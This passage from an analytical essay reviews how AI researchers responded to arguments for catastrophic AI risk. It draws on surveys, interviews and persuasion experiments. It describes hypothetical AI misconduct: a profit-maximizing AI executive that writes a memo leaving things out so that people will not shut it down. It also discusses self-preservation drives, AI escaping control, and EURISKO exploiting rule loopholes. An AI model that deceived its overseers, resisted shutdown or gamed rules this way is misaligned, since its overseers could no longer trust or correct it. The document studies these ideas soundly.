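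He also doubted that a machine could keep its goals unchanged as it learned. His example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own concepts and rules. In 1981 it won a national wargame tournament with a strange fleet that exploited loopholes in the rules. After the organisers changed the rules, it found a different loophole and won again in 1982. But Lenat had to weed out its many bad ideas, and he eventually had to limit its ability to modify itself because some changes damaged its control structure. Geist argued that any machine that invents new concepts risks changing what its goals mean.

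This is a real objection to the third part of premise 5, since a machine may have a reason to preserve its goals and still fail to do so. But it is not reassuring, because Geist expected the goals to change into some analogue of the biological urges to survive and reproduce, which would make a machine's values even harder to control. EURISKO's victories also illustrate premise 6, because each new rule left another loophole. Geist's confidence that people were safe from superintelligence therefore rests almost entirely on his rejection of premise 2.

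Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, was much more favourable. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, he found the case built on premises 4 and 5 persuasive. He thought articles attacking Musk and Gates often missed the point by listing the limitations of existing AI, because keeping advanced machines safe may be hard enough to justify starting work decades ahead.

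Yet he considered premise 2 unsettled, and cited three people who doubted it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds its progress, which weakens the link between effort and improvement in Bostrom's formula. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit the same wall of complexity that human intelligence faces, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains.

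## What happens when AI researchers are given the missing premises

Nobody tested how AI researchers would have reacted in 2014 and 2015 if Hawking, Musk and Gates had explained why a machine would do harm. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, interviews and reading experiments between 2016 and 2026. Most participants had seen much more capable machines than anyone had in 2014, which probably made the premises easier to believe. The results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what a fuller warning would have achieved.

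### How many researchers knew the argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field asked them how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for premise 5.

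According to the abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is a mistake. That 21 percent knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. At least 37 percent had therefore heard of the term, as had some of the 63 percent.

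Among academics, 70 percent had at most heard of it. Experts often don't know terms from outside their specialism, and 43 percent of the whole sample had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory. Still, the survey took place about ten years after *Superintelligence*, and familiarity is unlikely to have been greater in 2014.

Many respondents also accepted the idea without knowing the term well. About half (51 percent) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew the term well or fairly well. Some may have worked out the reasoning for themselves, and others may have got the belief from films.

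Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Both would make the sample better informed than AI researchers as a whole, although people hostile to the subject may also have been motivated to reply.

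### What researchers said when they heard premises 5 and 6

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Almost all had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the field's usual term for getting machines to do what people intend.

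The interviewer asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive with instructions to maximize profit, avoid exploiting people and avoid side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such instructions into mathematics that a machine can optimize, so the machine will not do exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous. This argument is roughly premise 6. The interviewer illustrated premise 5 with the same machine, which notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves things out. The interviewer explained that nobody had given this machine a survival instinct.

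The researchers were divided about both arguments. The people who analysed the interviews counted researchers as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point, even if they also called it invalid. The last column of the table is based on a stricter rule.

| Argument | Researchers who responded | Called it valid at some point | Called it valid and never invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will not do exactly what designers intend (premise 6) | 95 | 55 (58%) | at most 37 (39%) |
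| Machines will have reason to avoid shutdown (premise 5) | 91 | 55 (60%) | 40 (44%) |

The researchers most like the audience of 2014 are the 57 or so who had never heard of AI alignment. Thirty of them, just over half, accepted the argument for premise 6. The proportion was a little higher among those who had heard of alignment, at roughly 25 of 39. So if Hawking had added a few sentences about goals to his BBC answer, he would probably have persuaded many researchers that there was a problem, and many others would have rejected the reason he gave.

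Some of those who rejected premise 6 expected engineers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, or to catch it in testing. Others thought that designers would choose better objectives, or that a machine need not be perfectly aligned to be safe. Some pointed out that people also have conflicting goals, and the world survives. The usual replies to premise 5 were that nobody would design a machine's objective that way, and that people or other AI systems would be watching the machine.

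Several of these replies deny a different premise. Someone who rejects premise 5 because designers will choose a safe objective is denying premise 6, and someone who relies on testing or oversight is denying premise 7. This suggests that a speaker who supplied one missing premise would often have needed to supply the next one as well. But the memo in the interviewer's example was a way of getting around oversight, and people who heard the example still appealed to oversight.

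Researchers' fields may also have affected their answers. Of those in computer vision, 57 percent rejected the argument for premise 6, compared with 30 percent of those in reinforcement learning, whose work involves writing reward functions and observing how machines respond to them. Each group had only about 20 people, and the gap almost disappeared for premise 5 (47 percent and 42 percent), so the difference could be due to chance.

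Five or six months later, 82 of the researchers answered a follow-up email. Of these, 51 percent said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent that they had done something new at work because of it. They were not asked which way their beliefs had moved, so the 51 percent is not a rate of persuasion. Of the people who had accepted premise 6 in the interview, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, while the figure for everyone else works out at about 60 percent. Perhaps some of the others accepted the premise later, or perhaps they had never thought about the subject before and now had an opinion.

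There are other reasons for caution. The interviewer skipped some questions when a researcher seemed uninterested or annoyed, and one person, who knew the study's purpose, sorted most of the answers into categories. A long private conversation is also a much better setting for an argument than a newspaper.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked about premise 6 on a far larger scale in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results from 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of those contacted. Some of them read a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 41 percent thought it pointed to a very important problem, and another 13 percent to one of the most important in the field. The problem also seemed harder than others in AI to 57 percent. But they did not generally consider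 it more valuable to work on now than other problems, a view close to Ng's in 2015.

It is hard to tell how much of this agreement the argument produced, because AI Impacts did not ask the same people what they thought before they read it. As the post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents it, the summary also carries Russell's name, so some respondents may have deferred to him because he wrote their textbook.

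Thomas Dietterich thought in 2015 that engineers could contain an intelligence explosion. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the survey's questions took the perspective of "AI-doomer" believers in existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. His complaint is stronger against the forecasts of catastrophe than against the question about Russell's argument, because respondents who thought the argument unimportant could say so.

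### Whether reading the argument changes minds

Field also ran the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. The first was an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the 2014 comment in which Russell set out premises 5 and 6. The second was a broader warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level machines. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

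Readers rated Russell's text the most favourably of the four, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on what they believed. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but this could easily have been chance.

This result counts against the idea that two good paragraphs would have won over the sceptics, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.75 on the five-point scale, the difference between two groups of 22 would have a standard error of 0.75 × √(2 ÷ 22), or about 0.23 points, and a difference of less than about 0.45 points would not be statistically significant. The experiment makes it unlikely that the texts would change many sceptics' minds, but it could have missed a modest effect.

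A much larger experiment, though not on AI researchers, found a modest effect. The blogger Scott Alexander recruited about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, with a post titled *AI Persuasion Experiment* that especially welcomed people who thought AI risk was stupid. The last digit of their birth date determined whether they read one of four essays on AI risk or a placebo essay on whether we live in a simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. The effects of the four essays differed significantly from that of the placebo but not from one another. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

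Half a point on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so Field would probably have missed an effect of this size. The two experiments are therefore compatible.

Alexander's readers also rated separate steps of the argument. Before reading the essays, they found it quite likely that a human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years (7.3 out of 10) and that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity (6.8). They were a little less sure that a superintelligence would turn hostile (6.4), the step that the warnings of 2014 had left unexplained. The essays raised this rating to 6.8. But they raised the rating for defeating humanity by nearly as much, so explaining a machine's motives does not seem to have been especially persuasive.

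Two readers' comments suggest why a single explanation could not suit everybody. One had been given the argument but still could not accept premise 4, finding it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if all it wanted was to turn the universe into paperclips. The other stopped reading an essay when its author assumed that readers would expect a clever machine to see through such a goal. This reader had never expected that and felt patronised. The reader also disliked the essay's reliance on important people who were worried, because an outsider could not tell whether the author had picked them selectively.

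As another commenter pointed out, people in Alexander's experiment could often tell whether they had read an essay meant to persuade them, and some may have raised their ratings out of politeness to a blogger they liked. Alexander had asked only about half of them for their opinions beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise, and both halves gave similar ratings afterward. This makes politeness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Only 2,347 people took the follow-up survey, compared with 3,627 who took the original, so the figure for lasting effects is less certain than the figure for immediate ones.

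For AI researchers, the source and style of an argument also seem to matter. In the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, about 28 machine-learning (ML) researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Russell's comment ranked in the middle. A talk by Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking machines, one of the pieces that dealt most directly with catastrophe, ranked near the bottom. The researchers often complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative and had too little empirical evidence.

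The study was small, everyone read the pieces in the same order, and liking a text is different from believing it. But the complaints suggest that Musk and Gates recommended a book poorly suited to researchers, since it was long and written by a philosopher. Researchers might have received premise 5 better in Russell's words than in Bostrom's.

The most recent test took place in March 2026, when Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if its developers went largely unimpeded. The talk lasted 13 minutes and was followed by a longer conversation, in which Kestin raised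 counterarguments, and then by questions.

The average estimate rose from about 51 percent to 57 percent, although most people did not change their answer. How much people changed their estimates depended on what they already knew.

| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
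| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

A natural explanation is that only the newcomers heard something new. Estimates before the talk were similar at every level of familiarity, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the newcomers did. However, the 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people.

This audience was also very different from a typical group of AI researchers. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50 percent, while researchers who answered a similar question for AI Impacts in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the survey had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who ran it. The talk is weaker evidence about sceptics than either reading experiment, which at least assigned people to different texts.

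### Why familiarity and concern go together

Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group sees AI as an agent that may escape control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety. For example, 41 percent of the people less familiar with instrumental convergence thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 29 percent of those more familiar with it.

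Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If that is right, the gaps in the 2014 warnings mattered a great deal. Other surveys show a similar pattern. Alexander found a correlation of 0.47 between knowledge of AI risk and concern about it. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates of them.

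But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, as Alexander pointed out. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are already worried about AI, that 60 percent of them and 10 percent of the others read the literature, and that reading it changes nobody's mind. The readers will be 120 worried people and 80 others, so 60 percent of them are worried. Of the 800 who have not read it, 80 are worried, or 10 percent. Concern is therefore six times as common among the readers.

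A third factor, whether someone expects people ever to build human-level AI, could also produce both familiarity and concern. Someone who thinks they never will has little reason to worry about it or to learn the vocabulary. In the 2022 interviews, researchers who thought this were less likely to accept the arguments for premises 5 and 6.

The choice of respondents can have the same effect. The correlation that Field found between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that others overstate the risk was −0.23, which is fairly weak, and the few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of it. They were about 9 percent of respondents, and their average agreement that the risk is overstated was 1.6 on the five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose that they also scored 2.4 points higher for familiarity, that familiarity had a standard deviation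 of 1.3, and that within each group it had no connection with belief. The standard deviation of the belief was about 1.2, so the correlation across the whole sample would be

−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2.4 × 1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.21

The two figures for familiarity are plausible guesses. People whose job is to worry about AI risk know the terms, so even a few of them can make it look as if knowing the terms causes worry.

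Selection worked in the other direction for the Harvard audience. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity and concern before the talk, presumably because people who knew and cared little about the subject did not attend.

Random assignment is the usual way around these problems, because it gives people an argument whether or not they were inclined to seek it out. In the two experiments that used it, or something close to it, the effect was half a point out of ten for blog readers and too small to detect for AI experts. This is some evidence that knowledge causes concern, but also that the correlations exaggerate how much. Years of study might still have a larger effect than one essay.

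They might also do the opposite. Thorstad examined the main defences of premise 5 more closely than most of the people surveyed will, and concluded in 2026 that none establishes a version of it strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.
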